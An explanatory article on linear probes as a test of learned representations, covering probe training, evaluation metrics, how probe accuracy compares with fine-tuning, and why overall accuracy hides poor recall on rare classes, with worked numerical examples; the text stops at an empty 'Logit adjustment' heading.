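# Linear probing as a test of representation quality, and what it can say about rare classes

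## What is a linear probe, and what numbers does it give?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger model to measure how well those numbers separate a set of classes. The larger model does not change during this training. Because the probe can only compare weighted sums of those numbers, a good result is mostly due to the numbers themselves. For this reason, probe accuracy has become a common score for models of images, text and single cells. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers because they take readings at many points in a network without affecting it.

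### From a model to a probe

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list at a given layer is that layer's *representation* of the input, also called its features. We write it as $z = f(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $f$ is the network's computation up to that layer. For example, the last block of ResNet-50, an image network much used in research, produces 2,048 channels, each a 7 × 7 grid of values. Averaging each grid gives a $z$ of 2,048 numbers for every picture.

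The probe multiplies $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of intercepts $b$. The result, $Wz + b$, holds one raw score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. If $z$ has 2,048 dimensions and the classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet, a photo collection used in much of this work, the probe has a little over two million adjustable numbers.

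To train the probe, one first turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s = Wz + b.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss here is 0.41; if the third is, 2.41. Training looks for the $W$ and $b$ that make the average loss over $n$ labelled examples small, usually with a penalty on large weights:

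$$\min_{W,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

The second term is L2 regularization. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to zero, so the probe is less able to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

This is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Two people with the same features, labels and $\lambda$ should in principle get the same predictions. But many probes are trained for only a fixed number of passes through the data, so their results can still vary somewhat with the random seed. For this reason, *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes a protocol with five probes per pretrained model, each trained from a different seed.

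Freezing the model ensures that the probe's accuracy measures the features the model already has. If training could also adjust $f$, it would change the features to suit the new labels, and the final accuracy would describe the changed features. Freezing also saves a lot of time, because one can compute each $z$ once and store it. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read saved features for 6,000 images a second from disk.

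A probe with two million parameters can fit its training examples very well without learning anything general, so researchers divide the examples into three sets. They fit $W$ and $b$ on the training set, choose settings, above all the value of $\lambda$, on the validation set, and compute the score on the test set, which they use for neither earlier step. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which evaluates OpenAI's image model CLIP, uses validation data to search a grid of 96 values of $\lambda$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$. It then merges the validation examples back into the training set, refits the probe, and reports performance on the unused split. For its main probe, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) takes 50 training images per ImageNet class, sets aside a tenth of them to choose among only three values of $\lambda$, and then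 refits on all 50,000.

Test accuracy estimates the probability that the largest entry of $\hat W f(x) + \hat b$ belongs to the correct class $y$, where $\hat W$ and $\hat b$ are the fitted weights and bias and $(x, y)$ is a fresh pair from the same source as the test set. It measures how well one fitted linear rule predicts these labels on this distribution of data. Changing the layer, $\lambda$, the number of labelled examples or the mix of inputs can change the accuracy even when the model stays the same. There may also be a better linear rule that the training set was too small to identify, and the features may hold information about the label that no linear rule can extract.

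### Following a class through the layers

That last possibility was close to what Alain and Bengio had in mind. They wanted to know what the successive layers of an image network contribute. Information theory doesn't help much here, because each layer computes its numbers from the layer before and so can't hold more information about the label than earlier layers or the raw pixels do (the data processing inequality).

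Probes gave the opposite result. On ImageNet, a probe on the raw input of ResNet-50 misclassified 99% of validation images, barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The error fell at almost every step, to 88% after the third block, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The two findings are compatible because a linear probe's error depends on the form of the information as well as its presence. In Alain and Bengio's example, a printout of an image file's raw bytes contains more information than a photograph of a lion, but only the photograph is useful to a person standing in front of the lion. On this account, the network's layers put the class into a form that a linear classifier can use.

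They also used probes to diagnose faults. They built a deliberately ill-designed 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained, and its loss looked reasonable, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

The steady improvement with depth does not hold as a general rule. Alain and Bengio's networks were trained on the same classes that the probes predicted, and this training directly pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable. Today's large models are mostly trained on some broader task, and the last layer may specialize in that. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models and found that the final layer's output, where probes are usually applied, was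 often not the best place to probe. For one version of the vision model DINOv3 on Quickdraw, a set of crude sketches, the standard probe scored 61.0%, and the best location inside the same model scored 68.0%. Odonnat and colleagues picked that location by looking at test scores, which somewhat inflates the gap. Even so, two models often differ by less than seven points, so a probe score from one layer is only a loose measure of the whole model.

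### Ranking models and finding properties

Two research communities took up the technique, and they wanted different things from it.

In vision, the linear probe became a way to rank pretrained models. Many of these models learn from unlabelled images or from captions, so they have no class predictions of their own to grade, and a linear probe supplies them. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) gives the usual rationale that a linear classifier has little discriminative power, so it has to rely on the quality of the features. A few months later, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the SimCLR training method, already described the protocol as widely used, with test accuracy as "a proxy for representation quality".

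An alternative to probing is fine-tuning, which trains the whole model further on the new labels and usually reaches higher accuracy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives two reasons the CLIP team still preferred probes. First, fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset, which can hide a failure to learn good general features in pretraining, while a linear classifier is too inflexible to make up for that failure. Second, probes have very few settings to tune, which mattered because the team compared 66 models on 27 datasets, a total of 1,782 evaluations. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, likewise note that probes do worse than fine-tuning and that people often prefer them because they need far less computing. Probe scores can differ little between models. In one table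 from *DINOv3* (2025), three leading models average 93.9, 93.7 and 93.0 across 12 small datasets.

Language researchers mostly used probes to find out what information a model had learned. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this work to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight used a similar method to study what kind of syntactic information, and how much, a translation system had learned without any built-in grammar. The label in such studies is a property the researcher cares about, such as part of speech or tense, and often the model never had to output it.

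These uses support different conclusions. A ranking keeps the labels and the probe recipe fixed while the model varies, so it can show that model A's features serve a linear classifier better than model B's on those datasets. This doesn't require either model to "know" anything about dog breeds or aircraft. A claim that a model encodes tense concerns a single model, and the probe's score alone is little evidence for it. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what score one could get by always guessing the most common label, from much simpler features, or from a probe trained on random labels (a "control task"). Even with good controls, high accuracy shows only what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as *decodability*, which means that one can read the property off the features, whether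 or not the model itself ever does.

### Scoring the predictions

So far "score" has mostly meant accuracy, but even a single comparison can mix several measures. Of the 27 datasets in the CLIP comparison, 20 use plain accuracy, four use an average over classes, and the other three each use a different measure. These differences matter a good deal when the classes differ in size.

In an invented example, a probe classifies 1,000 blood cells, of which 800 are T cells, 150 are monocytes and 50 are dendritic cells. A class's prevalence, $\pi$, is the share of examples that belong to it, so dendritic cells have $\pi = 0.05$. A confusion matrix counts the examples with each combination of predicted and true class.

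| | True T cell | True monocyte | True dendritic | Total predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted T cell | 780 | 20 | 10 | 810 |
| Predicted monocyte | 15 | 125 | 30 | 170 |
| Predicted dendritic | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total true | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all cells that fall on the diagonal, here (780 + 125 + 10) / 1,000, or 91.5%. It depends on the class prevalences in the test set, as Opitz (2024) stresses in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*.

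*Recall* is computed down a column. The probe correctly labeled 10 of the 50 true dendritic cells, so recall for that class is 0.20. *Precision* is computed along a row. The probe labeled 20 cells as dendritic and 10 of those labels were correct, so precision is 0.50. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower value when they differ. It equals twice the number correct divided by the sum of the row and column totals, which here is (2 × 10) / (20 + 50), or 0.29.

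| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cell | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Monocyte | 0.833 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Dendritic cell | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.286 |
| Unweighted average | 0.669 | 0.733 | 0.679 |

The bottom row contains two of the standard summaries. The average of the recalls, 0.669, is *balanced accuracy*, also known as macro recall. Opitz shows that it equals the accuracy the same classifier would have if every class were equally common and its error rates within each class stayed the same. The average of the F1 values, 0.679, is *macro-F1*. Some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which is 0.700 in this example, so the name alone doesn't show which one a paper computed. The difference is small here, but Opitz reports that it can reach 0.5.

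All of these figures depend on the probe's final decisions. Two others depend only on how the probe's scores for one class rank the examples. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 by chance. *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, is precision averaged over recall from 0 to 1, as the threshold for accepting an example falls.

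For example, a probe might rank five cells from highest to lowest dendritic score as a T cell, two dendritic cells and two more T cells. There are six pairs of one dendritic cell and one T cell, and the dendritic cell ranks higher in four of them, so AUROC is 0.67. Finding the first dendritic cell means accepting the top two cells, at a precision of 1/2, and finding both means accepting the top three, at a precision of 2/3. The average of these precisions, 0.58, is the usual estimate of AUPRC.

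The chance level of AUPRC is the prevalence of the class, which would be 0.05 for the dendritic cells in the larger example, so AUPRC values are hard to interpret without the prevalence. The same predictions can score very differently on AUROC and AUPRC. In a simulation with a rare positive class in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the rarity of a class does not by itself make AUPRC the better measure, although many people conclude that it does. AUROC counts every false positive equally, whereas AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking. The extra weight makes sense for a biologist who will examine only the twenty highest-scoring cells, but much less for one who needs to find every cell of the class.

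## Does a higher probe accuracy mean a better representation?

It depends on what the representation is for. Probe accuracy often predicts fairly well how models will do on other classification tasks. It can be a poor predictor of their performance after fine-tuning, and linear probing badly underrates one large family of image models.

Even among networks trained with the same method, no ranking by probe accuracy holds for every set of labels. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues used SimCLR to train four networks of the same kind, each on a million images from a different collection. They then fitted linear probes to each network on all four collections. On ImageNet, the network trained on ImageNet scored 64.4%, and the one trained on iNat21, a collection of plant and animal photographs, scored 51.9%. On iNat21, the ImageNet network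 scored 37.3% and the iNat21 network scored 49.3%. The network trained on remote-sensing images came first on its own collection and last on the other three.

The number of labels also affects a probe's accuracy. With 50,000 labelled images, a linear probe on SimCLR features trailed a network trained on all the labels by 11 points on Places365 (a collection of scenes), 23 on ImageNet and 58 on iNat21. That is about 137 labels per class on Places365, 50 on ImageNet and five on iNat21. Scarce labels explain only part of the gap on iNat21, since about 30 points remained even when the probe had all the labels.

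### Models that improve more with fine-tuning

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network called a masked autoencoder (MAE) to fill in missing pixels. They cut each picture into square patches and hid a random 75% of them. An encoder processed the visible patches, and a smaller decoder reconstructed the rest from the encoder's output. After training, they kept only the encoder as the pretrained model.

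One of the main alternatives to MAE was MoCo v3, a contrastive method, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar features for different pictures. The main comparison used ViT-L, a large vision transformer, for both methods. MoCo v3 led by 77.6% to 75.8% under linear probing on ImageNet, but MAE led by 85.9% to 84.1% after fine-tuning. MAE also led by 53.3 to 49.3 on a standard score for object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them.

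To see where the ranking of MAE and MoCo v3 changes, He and colleagues retrained only the last few of the network's 24 blocks. Retraining a single block raised the accuracy of an MAE with a shorter pretraining run from 73.5% to 81.0%, enough to put it ahead of MoCo v3. Retraining the last block is much like putting a nonlinear classifier on the frozen output of the block below. The frozen features therefore probably contained much of the class information, but in a form that a weighted sum couldn't use. He and colleagues call such features "strong but non-linear".

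Linear probe accuracy can mislead someone who is designing a model. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" compares decoders of different depths. With a decoder of one block, the encoder scored 65.5% under linear probing and 84.8% after fine-tuning. With eight blocks, it scored 73.5% and 84.9%. The paper's explanation is that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstructing pixels. If the decoder is too shallow to do this, the encoder's last layers have to do it, and the probe uses the output of those layers. Fine-tuning can adapt them to the new task, so the deeper decoder's eight-point advantage under probing almost disappears after fine-tuning.

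### Probes that learn where to look

A linear probe needs one vector for the whole image, so its accuracy depends on how that vector is made as well as on linearity. A vision transformer produces a separate vector, called a token, for each patch of the image. Researchers usually either average these patch tokens or use a special classification token that the network adds to them. Contrastive training encourages the network to summarize the image in one place, but training it to fill in missing patches doesn't. If a bird covers a tenth of the patches, averaging mixes its tokens with nine times as many background tokens.

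*Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) partly separates the two problems. It finds that even a small nonlinear network does poorly on averaged features from frozen masked autoencoders for bird sound. Probes that use the separate tokens do better, so averaging must lose useful information.

An attentive probe learns from the labels which tokens to use. In the simplest version, it learns one vector $u$, called a query, and compares it with each of the $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

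$$a_i = \frac{e^{u \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot x_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i x_i .$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and tokens that resemble $u$ get more weight. A linear classifier then takes the pooled vector $z$ as input. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) introduces a version called efficient probing. By default, it learns 32 queries and pools the tokens once for each query. It then shortens each result with a learned matrix and joins the shortened results. For ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer whose tokens have 768 numbers, the queries add about 25,000 parameters and the matrices about 590,000. With the classifier's 769,000, the total is 1.4 million, compared with 0.8 million for a linear probe.

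The paper's results for four ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet images show how much the choice of test matters. SimMIM and MAE learn by filling in masked images. DINO learns by matching features across different crops of an image, and iBOT combines the two methods. The nearest-neighbour test requires no training and labels an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features.

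| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Efficient probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Best minus worst | 61.9 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 1.2 |

DINO scores 26 points higher than SimMIM with a linear probe, but SimMIM scores one point higher after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning scores come from each model's original paper, so small differences between them mean little. For MAE, efficient probing closes half of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning. Closing the other half may require changing the features or using a still more flexible probe.

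The benchmark has since grown to 37 frozen encoders. *Efficient Probing heads*, by billpsomas, lists accuracies from 56.9% for DiT, an image generator, to 88.4% for the largest DINOv3 model, which has seven billion parameters. Seven encoders score between 87.1% and 88.4%. Masked models gain a lot from this kind of probe, but they still have five of the six lowest scores. At ViT-B size, DINO scores 77.1%, MoCo v3 76.2% and MAE 75.4%. The order is reversed in the fine-tuned scores that He and colleagues collected, with DINO at 82.8%, MoCo v3 at 83.2% and MAE at 83.6%. These gaps are small, and many of the listed probe accuracies were measured at the end of training instead of at its best point. Still, even with better pooling, frozen-feature accuracy does not seem to predict fine-tuned accuracy reliably.

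Attentive probing can also outperform linear probing on data other than photographs. In *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026), Davalas, Levantinos and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder on measurements of how chemical and biological samples scatter laser light. The linear probe did worse than fine-tuning on nine of 11 prediction tasks, and attentive pooling beat the linear probe on ten. In video research, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) uses attentive probing by default because it improved results for all the models compared. The drawback is that a more flexible probe's accuracy depends more on what the probe itself learns.

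### Does the ranking carry over to other datasets?

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of the linear probe. They took 26 models trained on ImageNet pictures without labels and scored them on ImageNet in five ways: by linear probing, by nearest neighbours, and by fine-tuning on all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labels. They then tested the models on eleven other datasets to see which ImageNet score best predicted how the models ranked there. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

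Linear probing had the highest average correlation, at 0.85, followed by nearest neighbours at 0.84. When the other datasets had new categories and models were tested on them with nearest neighbours, the correlation was 0.95 for linear probing on ImageNet and 0.62 for full fine-tuning. Linear probing was even better than full fine-tuning at predicting which models would do well when fine-tuned on the other datasets. The best predictor of fine-tuned performance was fine-tuning on a tenth of the ImageNet labels.

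One likely reason is that full fine-tuning on a dataset as large as ImageNet hides differences between models. In the table above, it shrinks a 27-point spread to about one point, and a ranking based on such small gaps is mostly noise. Marks and colleagues found several models whose fine-tuned accuracy was nearly equal on ImageNet but quite different on other datasets.

Marks and colleagues also dispute the idea that masked models learn especially nonlinear features. Most masked models are vision transformers, while many contrastive ones are ResNets, an older architecture. DINO and MoCo v3 exist in both forms, and the transformer version of each gained more from fine-tuning, relative to its linear-probe score, than the ResNet version did. So architecture may explain much of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because MAE and MoCo v3 swapped places when both were ViT-L, and the four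 models in the table are all ViT-B. Marks and colleagues also name only four models in the masked or "generative" group, so a high average correlation over 26 models is weak evidence about that group. They also tested only classification, not other uses such as object detection.

Linear probing looks most reliable when the models being compared are similar. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) reports a roughly linear relationship between linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy among ResNets that differed mainly in depth and width.

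### How the recipe changes the scores

A linear probe leaves few choices open, which is part of its appeal, but those few can matter a lot. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, ran 100 models through one shared pipeline on six classification datasets of satellite and aerial images, and studied how much individual choices changed the results. The average scores of the five best models were within 1.2 points of each other, so a small change in scores can change which model ranks first.

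The penalty on large weights, $\lambda$ in the probe's loss, can change scores by far more than that. Across 41 settings of the penalty, the test accuracy of the same model on the same dataset varied by 12 to 38 points. Many of those settings are too extreme for anyone to choose, but even the default in scikit-learn, a popular software library, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average and 7.8 in the worst case. The best value also depends on the model. For two DINOv3 models, the typical best penalties differed by a factor of about 400, so using one value for every model favours some over others.

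Differences in scale probably explain part of this. If a model's features are numerically small, the probe needs large weights, and a fixed penalty on large weights then hurts that model more than others. A fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, causes a similar problem. The usual remedy is to rescale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1. Marks and colleagues found that normalizing features did almost nothing for DINO but greatly helped some other models, especially masked ones. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) rescales features to avoid tuning the learning rate for each model.

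Probe settings borrowed from another model can make a good model look bad. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) describes applying DINO's published probe settings to a new model and getting a much lower score than its nearest-neighbour accuracy had suggested. It also notes that some groups search 30 configurations, and others more than a hundred, before reporting a linear-probe score. It is hardly fair to compare their results with those of a group that tried only one. Lehmann and colleagues avoid having to choose a learning rate by using L-BFGS, a solver that sets its own step sizes. In a small trial, 80 fits with L-BFGS took 1.4 minutes, while a search over learning rates with the more common Adam method needed 960 fits and 72.5 minutes. Average accuracy was about the same, at 80.0% with L-BFGS and 79.7% with Adam.

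The effect of layer and pooling on accuracy depends on the type of probe. In *Attention, Please!*, linear-probe accuracy for MAE drops from 67.7% at the last of 12 layers to 45.8% at the sixth, while accuracy with efficient probing drops only from 75.6% to 69.6%. Some of the linear probe's gain with depth may therefore come from class information moving to where a linear probe can use it, rather than from an increase in that information. For the satellite models, using the classification token instead of the average of all tokens lowered linear-probe scores by 0.6 points but raised nearest-neighbour scores by 4.4 points.

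Nearest neighbours and linear probes also ranked the satellite models differently. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.60, so the two tests put about four in five pairs of models in the same order. Marks and colleagues had found almost perfect agreement (a Spearman correlation of 0.99) after normalizing the features. Normalization and the satellite study's much more varied set of models may each explain some of the difference.

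A small difference in probe accuracy may just be sampling error. When Lehmann and colleagues compared pairs of their ten best models on individual datasets, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 73% of comparisons. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, since both models are tested on the same images, but it is a good reason not to read much into a lead of half a point.

### When to use a linear probe

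Much of the disagreement arises because people plan to use the model in different ways. Someone who will compute features once and train simple classifiers on them should care about linear-probe accuracy, because it measures almost exactly that use. Linear probing also takes little compute, and its scores are fairly easy to reproduce. Fine-tuning is coming to require too much compute to be a routine test. In the main comparison in *Attention, Please!*, for example, 11 of the 19 models have no fine-tuned score.

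Choosing a model by its linear probe accuracy can mean rejecting the better one if the model will be fine-tuned or used to locate things within an image. Fine-tuning on a small share of the labels is a more relevant test for the first use, and for the second, an attentive probe at least gives a score that depends on the separate tokens. Published scores are harder to use because papers tend to report the test that suits their own models. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) observes that papers on contrastive and similar methods mostly report linear probes, while papers on masked and other generative methods mostly report fine-tuning.

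### Scoring features without labels

All of these tests need labels. Several research groups have proposed measures that use only the geometry of the features. Choosing among thousands of public models would then take much less work. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared these measures with linear probe accuracy for 260 vision models on six datasets.

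RankMe, one of the better-known measures, estimates how many directions the features make use of. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the feature matrix, which describe how far the features extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If the features extend equally far in 50 directions and not at all in the others, RankMe is 50. The usual argument is that more directions give a linear classifier more ways to separate classes.

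Intrinsic dimension is a more local measure. For each of $N$ examples, $\mu_i$ is the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. In a space of many dimensions, these two distances tend to be nearly equal. Under some assumptions about how the points are distributed, the best estimate of the dimension is $N / \sum_i \log \mu_i$. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even though it extends in three directions, so features can have a high RankMe score and a low intrinsic dimension.

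Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable measure overall, with lower values going with higher accuracy. But its Spearman correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.76 on a dataset of flowers to only −0.18 on Places365, and among ResNets it was not statistically significant on four of the six datasets. RankMe's correlations with accuracy were weak to moderate across all models together, at 0.09 to 0.46, but were significant in 23 of 24 comparisons within a single type of architecture. RankMe may therefore help someone choose between two ResNets, but not between a ResNet and a transformer. A third measure, of how tightly the features cluster, worked well on most datasets for models trained without labels, but on none for models trained with labels.

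The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, had a correlation of 0.33 with linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, but only 0.04 with nearest-neighbour accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that the measure had mainly tracked how easily their least-squares solver could fit the probe. That solver also used the same penalty for every model, which favoured some models over others in the satellite study. They judged every measure by accuracy on frozen features, so a label-free measure could do very well in their comparison and still mislead someone who plans to fine-tune, by ranking SimMIM far below DINO.

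## How can overall accuracy be high when a rare class is mostly missed?

Overall accuracy weights each class by its share of the test data, so mistakes on a class with few examples hardly change it. The usual training loss weights classes the same way, which pushes a probe's decisions towards the common ones. Both effects can occur even when the representation separates the rare class fairly well.

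The weighting follows from the definitions. If a test set of $N$ examples has $n_k$ in class $k$, and the probe gets $c_k$ of those right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{c_k}{n_k} = \sum_k \pi_k r_k ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the prevalence of the class and $r_k$ is its recall. For the blood cells in the earlier example, the sum is 0.80 × 0.975 + 0.15 × 0.833 + 0.05 × 0.200 = 0.915. Dendritic cells contribute 0.01 to this total. If the probe had missed every one of them and done equally well on the others, overall accuracy would have dropped only from 91.5% to 90.5%.

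A class's recall can change overall accuracy by at most the class's prevalence in the test data. If a class makes up 1% of the test data, finding every example instead of none raises overall accuracy by one percentage point. Balanced accuracy gives each of $K$ classes a weight of $1/K$, so in a three-class problem the same improvement raises balanced accuracy by about 33 points.

### The majority-class baseline

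A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the largest class has a recall of 1 for that class and 0 for all the others, so its overall accuracy equals the largest class's prevalence. That is 80% for the blood cells. If one class had 99% of the examples, this baseline would score 99%, and a probe that scored 98.9% would do worse. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because, as Opitz shows, its chance level is $1/K$ for $K$ classes, regardless of how common each class is.

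Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a real case in *Distilling Long-tailed Datasets*. They studied dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. They trained whole networks on the synthetic images, but the identity above holds for any classifier. In one experiment, both the original training set and the test set were long-tailed, meaning a few classes had most of the examples. The ten classes in the test set ranged from 1,000 images down to five.

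A network trained on 10 synthetic images per class from MTT, an existing distillation method, reached 44.7% accuracy, while one trained on 50 per class reached only 12.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that the first network had assigned every test image to the largest class, which had 1,000 of the 2,238 images, or 44.7%. The second network had higher average recall, at 0.25 compared with 0.10 for the first.

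Even networks that do use their input can have similar accuracy but very different recall on rare classes. With 50 images per class, another existing method, DATM, scored 72.7% with an average recall of 0.47, and the new method that Zhao and colleagues proposed scored 73.2% with an average recall of 0.62. The five rarest classes made up half of the classes but only about 5% of the test images, 111 in all. Based on the published recalls for each class, DATM's network got about 42 of these images right and the new method's network got about 67, so average recall on these classes nearly doubled. By themselves, the 25 extra correct answers added only 1.1 points to overall accuracy.

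### One set of features, two thresholds

A probe can miss much of a rare class even when its features are quite informative. Suppose a probe gives each example a score $t$, a weighted sum of its features, and labels the example as rare if $t$ is above some threshold. The rare class makes up 1% of examples. Within each class, $t$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for the rare class and −1 for everything else.

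To maximize overall accuracy, the probe should label a score as rare when rare examples with that score outnumber common ones. The ratio of the two densities at $t$ is

$$\frac{e^{-(t-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(t+1)^2/2}} = e^{2t},$$

but there are 99 common examples for each rare one, so rare examples are in the majority only where $e^{2t} > 99$. The best threshold is therefore $\ln(99)/2 \approx 2.30$. That is well above the average score of the rare class itself, so the probe will miss most of that class. The table compares this threshold with the majority-class baseline and with a threshold of 0, halfway between the two means. The counts are for 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 are rare.

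| | Always predict common | Threshold 2.30 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare examples found | 0 | 97 | 841 |
| Common examples labelled rare | 0 | 48 | 15,707 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.00% | 99.05% | 84.1% |
| Rare-class recall | 0% | 9.7% | 84.1% |
| Common-class recall | 100% | 99.95% | 84.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 54.8% | 84.1% |
| Rare-class precision | undefined | 67% | 5% |

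At the accuracy-maximizing threshold, the probe detects fewer than one in ten of the rare examples, and its accuracy is only 0.05 points above the baseline. Moving the threshold to 0 raises recall to 84.1% but lowers accuracy by 15 points. The features and weights are the same at both thresholds. AUROC also stays at 0.92, because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

The probe now has higher recall, but 95% of the examples it labels as rare are false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed rare example is compared with a false alarm. If it is $c$ times as bad, the best threshold is $\ln(99/c)/2$. Overall accuracy corresponds to $c = 1$ and balanced accuracy to $c = 99$, which are both strong assumptions. With $c = 10$, the threshold is 1.15, and the probe finds about 440 of the 1,000 rare examples, with about 1,580 false alarms.

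The quality of the features still matters, because prevalence has much less effect on recall when the classes overlap less. If the means were +3 and −3, the accuracy-maximizing threshold would be $\ln(99)/6 \approx 0.77$, and the probe would find 98.7% of the rare examples. Low recall at the default threshold therefore suggests that the classes overlap, but it is a poor measure of how much.

### How prevalence gets into the logits

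Nobody chooses a threshold of 2.30 by hand. Training with cross-entropy leads to it automatically, given enough data. For examples with features $z$, let $P(k \mid z)$ be the proportion that belong to class $k$. The average loss on those examples is

$$-\sum_k P(k \mid z)\log p_k ,$$

and it is smallest when the predicted probabilities $p_k$ equal the true proportions. Bayes' rule relates these proportions to prevalence:

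$$P(k \mid z) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(z \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(z \mid j)} .$$

Here $p(z \mid k)$ is the density of the features within class $k$. It describes what members of the class look like, regardless of how many there are. Since softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, the ideal logits are the logarithms of these proportions, up to a constant that is the same for every class:

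$$s_k(z) = \log p(z \mid k) + \log \pi_k + \text{constant}.$$

Each logit therefore includes the log prevalence of its class. In the example, the rare logit minus the common logit is $2t + \ln(0.01/0.99)$, or $2t - 4.60$. This difference is zero at $t = 2.30$, so choosing the class with the higher logit puts the threshold there, which maximizes accuracy. The slope of 2 comes from the shapes of the two distributions, and the intercept of −4.60 comes entirely from prevalence. A probe trained on equal numbers of the two classes would ideally learn the same slope and an intercept of zero.

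If the features in every class are normally distributed with the same covariance, a change in prevalence affects only the ideal probe's intercepts $b$, not its weights $W$. Real features don't fit this exactly, so the weights can change somewhat too, but the intercepts are the first thing to check. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (De Alvis and Seneviratne, 2024) illustrates the effect with logistic regression, the two-class version of this kind of probe, where the boundary moves towards the rare class as the classes become more unequal in size.

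Political scientists have long dealt with the reverse of this problem. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset with 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year, of which only 1,042 were at war. Researchers can save most of the cost of collecting such data by keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful records, but a model fitted to this sample greatly overestimates the chance of war. If the sample had equal numbers of each, one could restore the true prevalence by adding the logarithm of 1,042/302,772, or about −5.67, to the logit for war. Someone interested in rare classes may instead want to remove the effect of prevalence from the logits.

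### Logit adjustment

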